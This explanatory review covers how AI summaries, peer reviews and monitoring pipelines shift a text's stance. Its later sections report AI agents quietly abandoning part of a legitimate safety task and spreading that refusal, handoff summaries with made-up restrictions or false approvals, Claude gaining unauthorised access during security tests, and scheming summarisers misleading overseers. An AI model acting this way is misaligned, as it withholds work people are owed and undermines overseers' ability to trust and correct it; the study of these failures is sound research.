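Each row adds up to 1, so 0.82 is the share of the penalty's own attribution that was negative. The penalty's share of all the negative attribution is a different figure, which would depend on how large the three effects were. If the effects were equally large, it would be 0.82 ÷ (0.58 + 0.82 + 0.75), or 38%. All three parts suppressed emotional words more than they encouraged them.

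Even a large negative effect from the penalty would be hard to interpret. The penalty mainly reduces wording that the model has come to use more than the reference does. If it were reducing emotional words, the most likely reason would be that the rest of the training had made them more common. The penalty would then be returning them to their original level, which can't explain why they ended up well below it.

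Krasitskii and colleagues also argue that emotional words are risky because people disagree about them, so models learn to avoid them to get a more reliable reward. But the objective maximises the average reward, and nothing in it rewards reliability. Suppose half of raters would give a heated summary 9 out of 10 and the other half 3, while everyone would give a flat one 6. Both average 6, so the objective favours neither. Training would favour the flat summary only if the heated one had a lower average. That could easily happen, particularly if the people hired to compare summaries think a summary should sound neutral, but then the cause would be their preferences, as learned by the reward model, and not the penalty.

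Two of the study's other comparisons conflict with the text that describes them. *Extractive* summaries copy sentences from the source, and *abstractive* ones use new wording. Krasitskii and colleagues write that abstractive summaries lost the most variance and extractive ones kept emotion better, which is what one would expect. But the variance is higher for abstractive summaries, at 0.208, almost the same as for the reference model, than for extractive ones, at 0.142. They also write that the loss was greater in Finnish and Hungarian, which express more meaning through word endings. But the variances in those languages, 0.163 and 0.175, are higher than the 0.121 for English.

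Both comparisons would fit the text if their figures were amounts of variance lost rather than variance remaining. But the English figure equals the variance the study gives elsewhere for RLHF with β = 0.10. We cannot tell which languages lost more variance without a figure for each language before preference training.

### A weaker penalty for emotional words

To remedy this, Krasitskii and colleagues reduce the penalty on emotional words only. They identify these words with a word list and a classifier, then multiply their penalty weight, β, by (1 − γ), so γ = 0.3 makes the penalty 30% weaker.

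| Training | Sentiment variance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.210 | 0.082 | 35.8 |
| RLHF with β = 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 36.8 |
| Weaker penalty, γ = 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 36.5 |
| Weaker penalty, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 36.3 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's summary. It is a rough measure of quality, and it hardly changed. The annotators' average rating for expressiveness rose from 2.1 to 2.9, more than half the way back to 3.4.

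Krasitskii and colleagues report that the remedy reduced the loss of sentiment by 18% to 22%, but by the figures in the table, it restored 42% of the lost variance with γ = 0.3 and 52% with γ = 0.5. Their percentages seem to understate the result, since they are close to the recovered variance divided by the reference model's total of 0.210 instead of by the amount lost.

The remedy may not need to single out emotional words. Halving β for every word, from 0.10 to 0.05, gave a variance of 0.184 and a ROUGE-L score of 36.2. The variance was better than with either version of the remedy, and the overlap was almost the same. A developer who trusted these results could lower the penalty for every word and skip the word list. If the relationship between β and variance turns out to be a mistake, there would be little reason to expect the remedy to work elsewhere.

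The study still gives some reason to think that preference training flattens summaries. The variance fell under both training methods, and the annotators could tell the difference. The models that softened anger in the browser summaries had almost certainly received some preference training, but so have nearly all commercial models, including those that add emotion.

### Edits that add emotional language

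One such case is in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students had written the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them using an expert's feedback. The models received the same drafts and feedback, so the researchers could compare the models' edits with the students'.

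The students' revisions changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5% in most categories. The models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. Abdulhai and colleagues say in their introduction that both roughly doubled, which overstates the large increases they measured.

The study shows that a model can have had preference training and still write more emotionally than the person whose text it is editing. That would be surprising if preference training simply removed emotion from a model's writing, but the study doesn't refute that idea, because it did not compare the same models before and after the training. Editing also differs from summarising, since an editor can add material and a summariser mostly removes it.

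The result also depends on how the researchers measured emotion. They counted words from a list that links each word to positive or negative sentiment or to emotions such as fear and trust. Formal arguments about technology are full of words like "benefit", "safety" and "risk", which may be on such a list even when the sentence is dry. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, removing much of the students' personal voice. An essay could therefore gain emotional words and still sound more detached.

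A text's stance can change separately from its tone. In another part of the study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and about half had access to GPT-4o mini. Essays that took no side were 69% more common among people who let the model write much of the text than among those without access. These heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Still, the result fits a pattern in which the wording becomes more emotional and the position more neutral.

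The clearest change of stance came when Claude Haiku was told to correct only grammar. A student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their persistent drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the comparison, dropped the "perhaps" and left a conclusion that no longer follows from the stated reason.

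Pauli and colleagues' paraphrases became milder, while these essays gained emotional words. Models may pull texts towards a moderate style of their own, which would explain both results. Propaganda and clickbait start out more intense than that style, so rewriting makes them milder, while a student's plain draft becomes more emotional. Reviews that moved towards neutral would also fit this pattern. TripAdvisor's summaries would not, unless their high scores come from the way VADER works.

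This is only a guess, since the studies used different models, tasks and measures. Someone could test it by writing the same argument at several levels of intensity, from flat to furious, and asking one model to paraphrase, edit and summarise each version. If the guess is right, the flat versions should become more emotional and the furious ones less so. If preference training only removes emotion, the flat versions should stay flat.

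## AI assessment of research, including research done by AI

A slightly misleading summary does little harm to someone reading out of curiosity, but reviewers and AI developers often have to decide things like whether to publish a paper or whether a new AI system is safe to release. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, link the use of language models in peer review to the rapid growth in submissions to the big AI conferences. Individual reviewers use the models for help, and conferences increasingly see them as a way to produce or support reviews. Funders with hundreds of proposals to rank have a similar reason to want help. More recently, AI developers have also had too much to read, because AI agents can produce research faster than people can read it.

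A paper's confident wording could affect a decision based on an AI review without anyone noticing. Suppose a paper uses "we demonstrate" when its results only justify "we found some evidence". The AI review lists "strong evidence" among the paper's strengths and gives it a 6, when more guarded wording would have earned a 5. The person deciding reads only the review and the score, and takes both as a judgement of the experiments.

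Two experiments in 2026 tested the middle step of this chain by changing a paper's wording and checking whether AI reviewers changed their scores.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

In October 2026, Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, half of which had been accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a high-confidence style and once in a low-confidence style, with instructions not to change its scientific content, length or structure. The confident versions had more *boosters* (words that stress certainty, such as "invariably") and fewer hedges.

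Six models then reviewed the papers, seeing one version at a time, and rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers set the acceptance threshold at 4.5.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident / cautious) | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
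| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models favoured the confident versions, and none of the six results is likely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher seven times as often as the cautious one. The effect was smaller than that ratio suggests, because Sonnet gave both versions the same score for 54% of the papers. Its average scores for the two versions differed by 0.4 points, slightly less than its scores typically vary when it reviews the same paper several times.

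A small shift in score can still change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold of 4.5, and Sonnet's average scores were close to that. Sonnet would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version. Some of those changes are noise, so the best estimate of the effect is that share minus the share accepted only in the other version. The difference is about 18 percentage points for Sonnet, 12 for GLM, and 5 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, but only because they scored nearly every paper well above 4.5. A conference that used such generous reviewers would have to raise the threshold, and their higher scores for confident wording would then affect decisions too.

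Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had Opus rewrite the papers so that the English sounded either more or less native. This made no consistent difference to the scores, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the effect of confidence. The test could detect a preference for native-sounding English, since GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini all clearly favoured those versions when the researchers told them to give substantial weight to linguistic style.

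Sonnet's ratings of the original papers matched the human reviewers' ratings more closely than any other model's did and, by the study's measure, more closely than the human reviewers' ratings matched one another. A conference that chose an AI reviewer for its agreement with people would therefore have picked Sonnet, the model with the strongest preference for confident wording. No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether human reviewers would have been less influenced by the wording.

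### A penalty for hedging more than a reward for confidence

The cautious rewrites were further from the originals than the confident ones were. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, close to the 1.45 that Jang and colleagues counted in recent abstracts from AI conferences. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. An 8,000-word paper would have about 6 hedges in the confident version, 12 in the original and 110 in the cautious version, a rate few researchers reach.

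The scores of the original papers show the same imbalance: an ordinary paper stands to lose more by becoming very cautious than it would gain by becoming bolder. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher. In a further test with GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini, adding hedges to the confident versions without changing the surrounding text lowered the scores from all three models. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, significant only for Sonnet, and adding boosters to the cautious versions did not reliably raise scores.

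The rewrites may also have changed the content. The researchers demonstrate their method on a passage from their own introduction, which describes a way of changing a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". The cautious version changes this to "while seeking to preserve" the content, a weaker claim that a reviewer could fairly give less credit. The confident version also changes the meaning, by adding "invariably" to the original claim that papers in different styles differ in content and quality.

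An AI reviewer usually can't rerun an experiment, and the authors know things about it that they leave out of the paper. If authors hedge honestly, their hedges are useful evidence about how far to trust a result, and a reviewer shouldn't ignore them. But authors choose their own wording, and the cautious versions here were based on the same data as the confident ones. Once authors know that hedging lowers their scores, they have a reason to delete hedges, and those that remain become a poorer guide to the strength of the evidence.

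### Which kinds of rhetoric move the score

"Confidence" covers several habits of writing. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested six aspects of a paper's presentation separately. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The study used 120 ICLR submissions, 20 from each of six ranges of human ratings, so that weak and strong papers were equally represented.

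GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in both directions on all six aspects, which produced 2,880 versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed these versions, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score, in points. The gap is the difference between the two directions.

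| Aspect of the paper | More assertive, broader or more elaborate | More cautious, narrower or plainer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
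| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The gaps are largest for the three aspects closest to stance, which are how good, how new and how general the authors make their results sound. Fancier vocabulary had no effect on the score. Stating claims and novelty more modestly lowered the score nearly twice as much as stating them more boldly raised it, which resembles the penalty for hedging in the October study.

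The emphasis on comparisons had the largest effect, but it is also the hardest to call a bias. If a rewrite moves a comparison out of a crowded table and into the text, a reviewer may judge the paper better because the evidence is easier to find. Li and colleagues accept that clarity should count. Their rewriters also had more freedom than Opus did in the October study. They could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, as long as they preserved the findings and the reported values. Automatic checks protected elements such as citations, labels and equations, but preserving the findings depended on the rewriters following instructions.

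The effects are modest on average. The largest gap in the table is less than half the 1.36-point drop in scores under the strict prompt. Still, changing the emphasis on comparisons shifted the probability of a weak accept or better by 13 percentage points on average, and with one combination of rewriter and reviewer, the more emphatic version scored 0.93 points higher.

The strict prompt mostly made reviewers give lower scores overall, and did not consistently make them less sensitive to rhetoric. General demands for rigour may be the wrong remedy, since the prompts that helped in earlier sections addressed a specific fault, with either a question about spin in a trial abstract or an instruction to a research agent to match its claims to the evidence.

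The choice of reviewer mattered more. Averaged over the six aspects, the cautious, narrower or plainer versions scored about 0.33 points lower with Claude Sonnet 5 and no lower with GPT-5.5. In the October experiment, GPT-5.5 also had the smallest difference in average scores, while an earlier Sonnet model had a larger one. Two studies are limited evidence, but they suggest that a conference could reduce the problem by testing reviewers before choosing one.

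Li and colleagues also report that rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers that originally scored low and reduce the scores of those that originally scored high. This finding is weaker than it looks, because AI reviewers' scores vary from one reading to the next. A paper that happened to score high the first time will tend to score lower the second time, even if nobody changes a word. Comparing the two directions of a rewrite avoids this problem, because both start from the same original.

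Authors can't count on getting a paper accepted just by rewriting it repeatedly. When the rewriters made all six aspects bolder at once, Opus 4.8's versions gained substantially, but GPT-5.5's gained almost nothing. Further rounds of rewriting brought smaller and smaller gains.

### What this suggests about summaries

In both experiments, the models read the whole paper and scored it, but were not asked to summarise it neutrally. A model that scores a hedged paper too low might still summarise it accurately.

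The written reviews are closer to summaries, because they condense a paper into strengths and weaknesses for someone else to read. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had another model label each positive or negative remark by subject. Reviews of the confident versions were more favourable about presentation, as one might expect, but also about the methodology, the theory and the contribution. A conference official who reads such a review gets a more favourable account of the methods, with no sign that the paper's wording caused the difference.

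A conference could instead have one model summarise each paper and another score the summary. If the summary were as confident as the paper, that confidence would probably still affect the score. In Yun and colleagues' experiment on clinical trials, summaries of abstracts with spin influenced AI judges about as much as the abstracts themselves did.

But summarisers often make cautious claims sound more certain. If they removed most of the hedges from the cautious version of a paper, its summary might score nearly as well as the confident version's. The penalty for hedging would shrink because the official would no longer see the authors' doubts, which could be worse than the original problem if the doubts were justified. Someone could test this by summarising both versions of the 504 papers and having the same reviewers score the summaries. The carry-over ratio would show how much of the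 difference in scores remained, and counting the hedges would show whether the summaries had kept the authors' caution.

### Research too large for anyone to read

AI developers may soon need summaries of research that their own systems have done. Suppose AI agents have produced 10,000 pieces of safety research, and a company has to decide whether to deploy a new model based on that research. Nobody can read all of it, some of it is wrong, and many pieces may share the same mistakes. One proposal is to have a capable model write a short summary of the research, which a person then uses to assess the risk.

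In July 2026, researchers tested a toy version of this idea with 48 invented languages. They took the grammar rules from a database of real languages so that the results would look natural. For each language, a strong model, which represented the research agent, studied 100 short phrases with English translations and wrote a summary of the grammar. A weaker model, which represented the human overseer, then used the summary to try to translate 40 new phrases. Every model had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

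| What the student, Gemma 3 12B, received | New phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's best summary | 43% |
| The summary and all 100 examples | 50% |

The best summary was about 110 words long. The difference between 40% and 43% is within the margin of error, so the summary was about as useful as all the examples it came from. Having both the summary and the examples was better still, which suggests a summary could also help people who plan to check the underlying research.

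Other models wrote much less useful summaries. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the task itself, it translated 93% of the new phrases correctly, close to Opus's 99%, but its best summary helped the student only about as much as 15 examples. A model can be good at research and poor at explaining what it found. An overseer who judged a model's summaries by the quality of its research could easily trust them too much.

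The wording also affected how well the student could use the information. Opus's summary helped the student more than the complete rulebook the researchers had used to create the languages. The summary still did better after they cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had included, so the advantage came from how Opus expressed the rules. A good summary may therefore need to depart from its source's wording, so such changes are not necessarily faults.

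Overseers check answers more often than they produce them, so the researchers also asked students to judge whether a translation was correct. With Opus's summaries, Gemma was right up to 77% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B, a student too weak to translate even with a summary, was right 64% of the time, compared with 51% when it had only the glossary. This accuracy is better than guessing but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a powerful AI system.

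The invented languages also make the overseer's task easier than it would be in real research, because they have only a few rules, most of which come up often, and there is a correct answer to check. In safety research, the most important finding may be a single strange result among thousands of reassuring ones. When the length limit fell below 150 tokens, the models had to leave out some rules, and a summariser that sensibly kept the most widely useful rules would drop the rarest first.

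### Summarising evidence that conflicts

The phrases in this experiment have no stance to carry over, but a summary can still add one by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. To test this, the researchers corrupted some examples by putting the invented language's words in the wrong order while leaving the English translation unchanged. The other examples kept the correct order, so the evidence conflicted.

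All the summaries got worse as the share of corrupted examples rose, but the models handled uncertainty differently. Opus 4.8 often did not commit to a word order, while Sonnet 4.6 kept stating one even when half of the examples were wrong. A reader of Sonnet's summary would have had little reason to suspect that the evidence was mixed.

The researchers print what both models wrote about one language in which the object comes first, then the subject, then the verb. With half of the examples corrupted, Sonnet wrote that the basic order was object, verb, subject, "but flexible". Sonnet had given the same wrong order, without the hedge, when the examples were clean, so the corruption didn't cause the mistake.

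Opus wrote that the subject, object and verb could come in any order, and told the student to identify the object by a prefix instead. The advice about the prefix was useful because the corruption had not affected the prefixes, but the claim about word order was false. The true order still appeared in half of the examples, and each of the five wrong orders appeared in about a tenth. A better summary would have reported that one order was about five times as common as any other and that half of the examples contradicted it. An overseer needs to know both the most likely answer and how much evidence contradicts it, and neither model reported both.

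The corrupted examples also disagreed with one another, which makes the true order easier to spot than it usually is in conflicting research. If 50 studies share a flawed method, they will agree on a wrong answer, and a summariser that looks for conflict will find less of it. The researchers suggest testing shared errors next.

The researchers' most serious caveat is that the method fails if the summariser is scheming, that is, pretending to cooperate while secretly working against its overseers. Opus was trying to help the student in every test. When the researchers told Opus that the student held a false belief about a language, it adapted its summary to correct the belief in 44 of the 48 languages. A dishonest model could use the same skill to reinforce an overseer's mistakes.

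The researchers propose checking a summary by testing whether someone who has read it can predict the results of the original research. This would expose a summariser that exaggerated throughout. But a scheming summariser could be accurate about nearly everything and mislead only about the few results that mattered to its goals. It might then pass, unless the test happened to include those results.

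### A shared notebook at Anthropic

A model can withhold effort without an elaborate plan to deceive. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which models quietly do less than their best across many pieces of work, and argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it. The report's section on failures in the company's safety processes describes a small case of withheld effort.

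The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes how Anthropic had a group of Claude agents research training data that can make models behave badly. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their work to an automated scoring system. Staff rarely dealt with the agents directly and mainly followed the scores, summaries and the datasets the agents produced.

One agent raised a concern about the task in its reasoning. It accepted that the work was legitimate safety research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, where other agents read it and began following it. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had given up on part of the task.

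The first agent's reluctance was a stance towards its work, and it spread easily from agent to agent through the written record, but it did not reach the staff through the sources they were following. Scores and datasets could hardly have conveyed it, because they show the agents' results but not their reasons for choosing one approach over another. The summaries could have, but the blog post doesn't describe their content. They may have left out the agents' decision or mentioned it too mildly for anyone to act on.

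As part of the company's case on sandbagging, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* argues that a severe slowdown would be obvious at the project level and that researchers remain involved and sceptical of what models produce. The episode partly supports this argument, since a person did notice the slow progress and three days is not very long. But the same post points out that researchers need a reason to become sceptical, and steady scores don't give them one. A smaller loss of effort, or one on a project with no expected pace, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

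In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi guesses that this was a failure of process, perhaps combined with a failure of trust, and not a sign that Claude had bad aims. On this view, it may be a mistake to want a model to go along with every request of this kind, but a model that refuses should do so openly, and its developer should make that possible. The agent recorded its decision where anyone with access to the notebook could read it, but it lacked, or did not use, a way to bring the decision to a person's attention.

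A summary could reveal the agents' reluctance if its instructions asked for any part of the task that they had declined or changed. A summary of what they had achieved might be accurate but never mention it. Either way, the agents would need to have left a record of their reluctance for a summary to include it. These agents explained themselves in plain words, but *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* warns that such problems will be far harder to trace if later agents stop writing down their reasons.

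## Summaries of activity logs in safety monitoring

An AI system's activity logs record what users asked for, what the model wrote and what it did. A popular service produces far more logs than anyone could read, so people who monitor it for misuse mostly see what other software passes on to them.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button could be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one request at a time can't distinguish the two, so Anthropic kept its classifiers and added a second system that uses hierarchical summarization.

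1. A model summarises each interaction. It condenses everything the user sent and everything Claude produced, sometimes hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that includes the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user has been doing and what harm it might cause.
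3. The model assigns a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. It can do this for single interactions, for the user's overall activity or for both.
4. The report cites a few representative interactions.
5. The harm tier determines which cases go to people. A reviewer reads the report first. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

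The system sometimes caught problems that its instructions didn't list, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

To check the first step, members of Anthropic's safety team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, which came from both real users and staff playing attackers. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Accurate meant containing no invented content, and complete meant covering everything important. Neither criterion was about stance. If a user falsely claims to be testing their own website, the summary "The user is testing their own website" contains no invented content, though a careful rater might still have marked it down.

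*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of AI log analysis, notes that common word-overlap scores like ROUGE only partly reflect how useful a summary is to someone handling an incident.

The user-level reports were harder to check, so Sumers and colleagues compared the reports' harm tiers with the reviewers' decisions. But the reviewers started from the reports. If a report made harmful activity sound innocent, the reviewer would probably have stopped there, and the report would have counted as correct. The comparison was therefore much better at finding false alarms than missed cases.

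### Newer monitoring systems

More recent accounts are mostly about AI companies' own agents, and the monitors they describe read the agents' transcripts directly. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), Anthropic uses one model to flag suspicious activity and a second stage to filter out false alarms. About 50 transcripts a week reach human researchers. This monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, reports that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

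OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user.

Outsiders can't tell how well these systems work, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks get past the later filter and reach a person. The 2025 check was similarly limited because it measured the first summaries much more thoroughly than the result of the whole process.

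### When a user's explanation becomes a fact

A log contains descriptions written by the user or agent under review, who may have a reason to make their actions sound harmless. Suppose a user writes "I'm checking the buttons on our new site" and has Claude click an advert. Here are two possible summaries.

- "The user tested a button on their own website."
- "The user said they were checking their own website. Claude clicked an advert on another company's page."

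The first summary adopts the user's explanation, while the second attributes it to the user and reports what Claude did. Asking for the user's intent, as Anthropic's system does, may make the first kind of summary more likely, because what the user wrote is often the only direct evidence of intent.

Attribution can also disappear before anyone summarises the log. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents tasks that came with misleading advice from the user, and used another model to search the agents' writing for statements that showed whose idea something was. First-person statements such as "I think" more than doubled when the advice was misleading, and the published examples show agents presenting the user's suggestion as their own intuition. Even a faithful summary of such a log would attribute the user's mistake to the agent.

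People make similar errors. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It reported that Claude appeared to have attacked the systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now thought Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. It would have been accurate to report that Claude said it was in a simulation.

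### Carry-over through two stages

Suppose two logs record the same actions, but in one the user also gives an innocent explanation. A rater scores each log from 0 to 10 for how harmless it looks, then scores the summaries. If the carry-over ratio is 0.8 at each stage, the scores might look like this.

| Text | With explanation | Without explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
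| Interaction summary | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| User-level report | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The final gap is 64% of the original, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Multiplying the ratios is valid whenever the same rater scores the same cases throughout, since the middle gap cancels out. It is uncertain whether both ratios would be 0.8. The example assumes that the explanation affects all of a user's interactions equally, and that the second stage processes summaries in the same way the first processes logs.

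That second assumption could easily be wrong. A model that reads 300 summaries mentioning website tests might treat the repetition as confirmation, even though every mention comes from the same person. If the second ratio were 1.25, the gap would return to its original size (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

Some attenuation may not affect which users get reviewed. If people review only users who score below 5, they review the user without an explanation and not the one with an explanation, whether the scores come from the logs or from either kind of summary.

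The ideal ratio isn't necessarily 0 here. Many people who say they are testing their own website really are, so a reviewer should give the explanation some weight. But the reviewer can't decide how much without knowing that the explanation is only the user's claim.

Once the first stage drops that information, the second stage can't restore it. Suppose that in log A, Claude signs in to the website's administration page, which is good evidence that the user controls the site. In log B, the user merely claims to own it. If both logs produce the summary "The user tested a button on their own website", the second model gets the same words in each case. Writing *s* for the first summariser and *t* for the second:

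if s(A) = s(B), then t(s(A)) = t(s(B))

Language models choose words partly at random, so the two reports might differ, but the differences would not depend on which log was the source. The second model could add "reportedly" to every claim, but that would cast equal doubt on logs A and B. Recovering the difference between the logs requires going back to them.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

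Agents that work for a long time have a similar problem with their own notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent reaches that limit, it summarizes its work and continues from the summary without most of the earlier record. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex do this automatically, often without anyone reading the summary.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether these handoff summaries contain permissions or requirements that the record contradicts. The tasks involved invented customer records, reports and code. Each task had a ledger that listed which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Partway through, the agent had to write a summary, and a new copy of the model, the successor, continued from it without seeing the original request or the earlier work.

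A program flagged sentences that seemed to conflict with the ledger, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 checked them. The table shows how many summaries of new tasks contained an error that both copies confirmed.

| Model | False restriction | False approval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13 of 1,044 (1.2%) | 1 of 1,044 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26 of 1,094 (2.4%) | 14 of 1,094 (1.3%) |

The true rates are probably higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag. Chu also read 60 items from an earlier set and found a dozen errors that the two copies of Claude had not confirmed. Two much larger open models had similar error rates, 1.3% to 1.7% for false restrictions and 0.2% to 0.9% for false approvals.

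Many of the errors resemble the changes of stance in earlier sections. Half of the 42 false approvals that Chu traced followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron runs scheduled jobs). Another 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn. On the tasks used to develop the study, most false restrictions began as a guess in the agent's reasoning, such as "I might need approval", which the agent then stated as a requirement in its summary.

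To test whether these sentences affected the successor, Chu reset each task to the handoff and ran the successor four times with the original summary, then four more times with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. For false restrictions, Chu recorded whether the successor asked for confirmation at least once.

| Tasks | Original summary | False restriction removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
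| Development tasks | 251 of 256 runs | 151 of 256 runs | below 0.001 |
| New tasks, planned test | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 0.58 |
| New tasks, first follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 0.027 |
| New tasks, second follow-up | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 0.11 |

The large effect on the development tasks did not replicate in the planned test. The first follow-up found a smaller effect, but Chu ran it only after seeing the planned test fail. Leaving out one of the follow-up's two groups of tasks also raises its p-value to 0.096. Together, the four results are weak evidence that removing a false restriction helps in general.

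The errors also differed between the two sets of tasks. The agent had usually invented the restriction on the development tasks, but on the new ones it had usually asked to act on the wrong document or system, been refused, and then written a general rule in its summary. Removing the rule did not give the successor the name of the right target, which may be why it kept asking. When Chu replaced the false sentence with the true permission, the number of runs with a request fell from 126 to 43 in the planned test.

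False approvals had more serious effects. Successors took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries, 7 of 120 with the false approvals removed, and none when they had the full history. Chu decided to combine these runs only after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task. A later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. The larger models' false approvals led to no unauthorised actions, but nearly all of those approvals came from one kind of task, in which gpt-oss-20b also seldom acted on false approvals.

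Chu cites OpenAI reports of similar problems during training. In one, an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. In another, OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries and 0.27% of another's because they contained instructions to hide failures and invent missing data.

A false approval could mislead a monitor as well as the successor. If the monitor reads only the part of the log after the handoff, it will find an unauthorised action that appears to have written permission.

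Chu reduced false restrictions by replacing a vague sentence in the standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. This worked because the rules and requests named every required approval, which may not be the case in real workplaces.

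### A missing experiment

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether an agent's favourable description of its own work survives in a log summary and changes a reviewer's decision. In the closest published study, *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers changed only the reasoning in agents' logs, and AI judges became more likely to accept failed tasks as successes. The study did not use summaries or human reviewers.

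Anthropic made a similar comparison on one of the security incidents. Its offline monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a single transcript, but the actions were identical in both cases and the difference is large.

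For a direct test, researchers could collect logs of harmful and harmless activity and prepare two versions of each, with the same actions and results. One version would include a favourable explanation from the user or agent, and the other would have neutral text of the same length. A system like Anthropic's would summarise both versions. Each reviewer would see only one summary from each pair and decide whether to investigate. Other reviewers would make the same decision from the full logs.

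The main result would be the difference in how often reviewers investigated the two versions. Dividing the difference for the summaries by the difference for the full logs would give a carry-over ratio based on decisions instead of ratings. The harmless logs matter because a system that ignored every explanation could do well on the harmful logs but flag too many innocent users for review. A further set of summaries, written with instructions to attribute every explanation, would show whether attribution helps.

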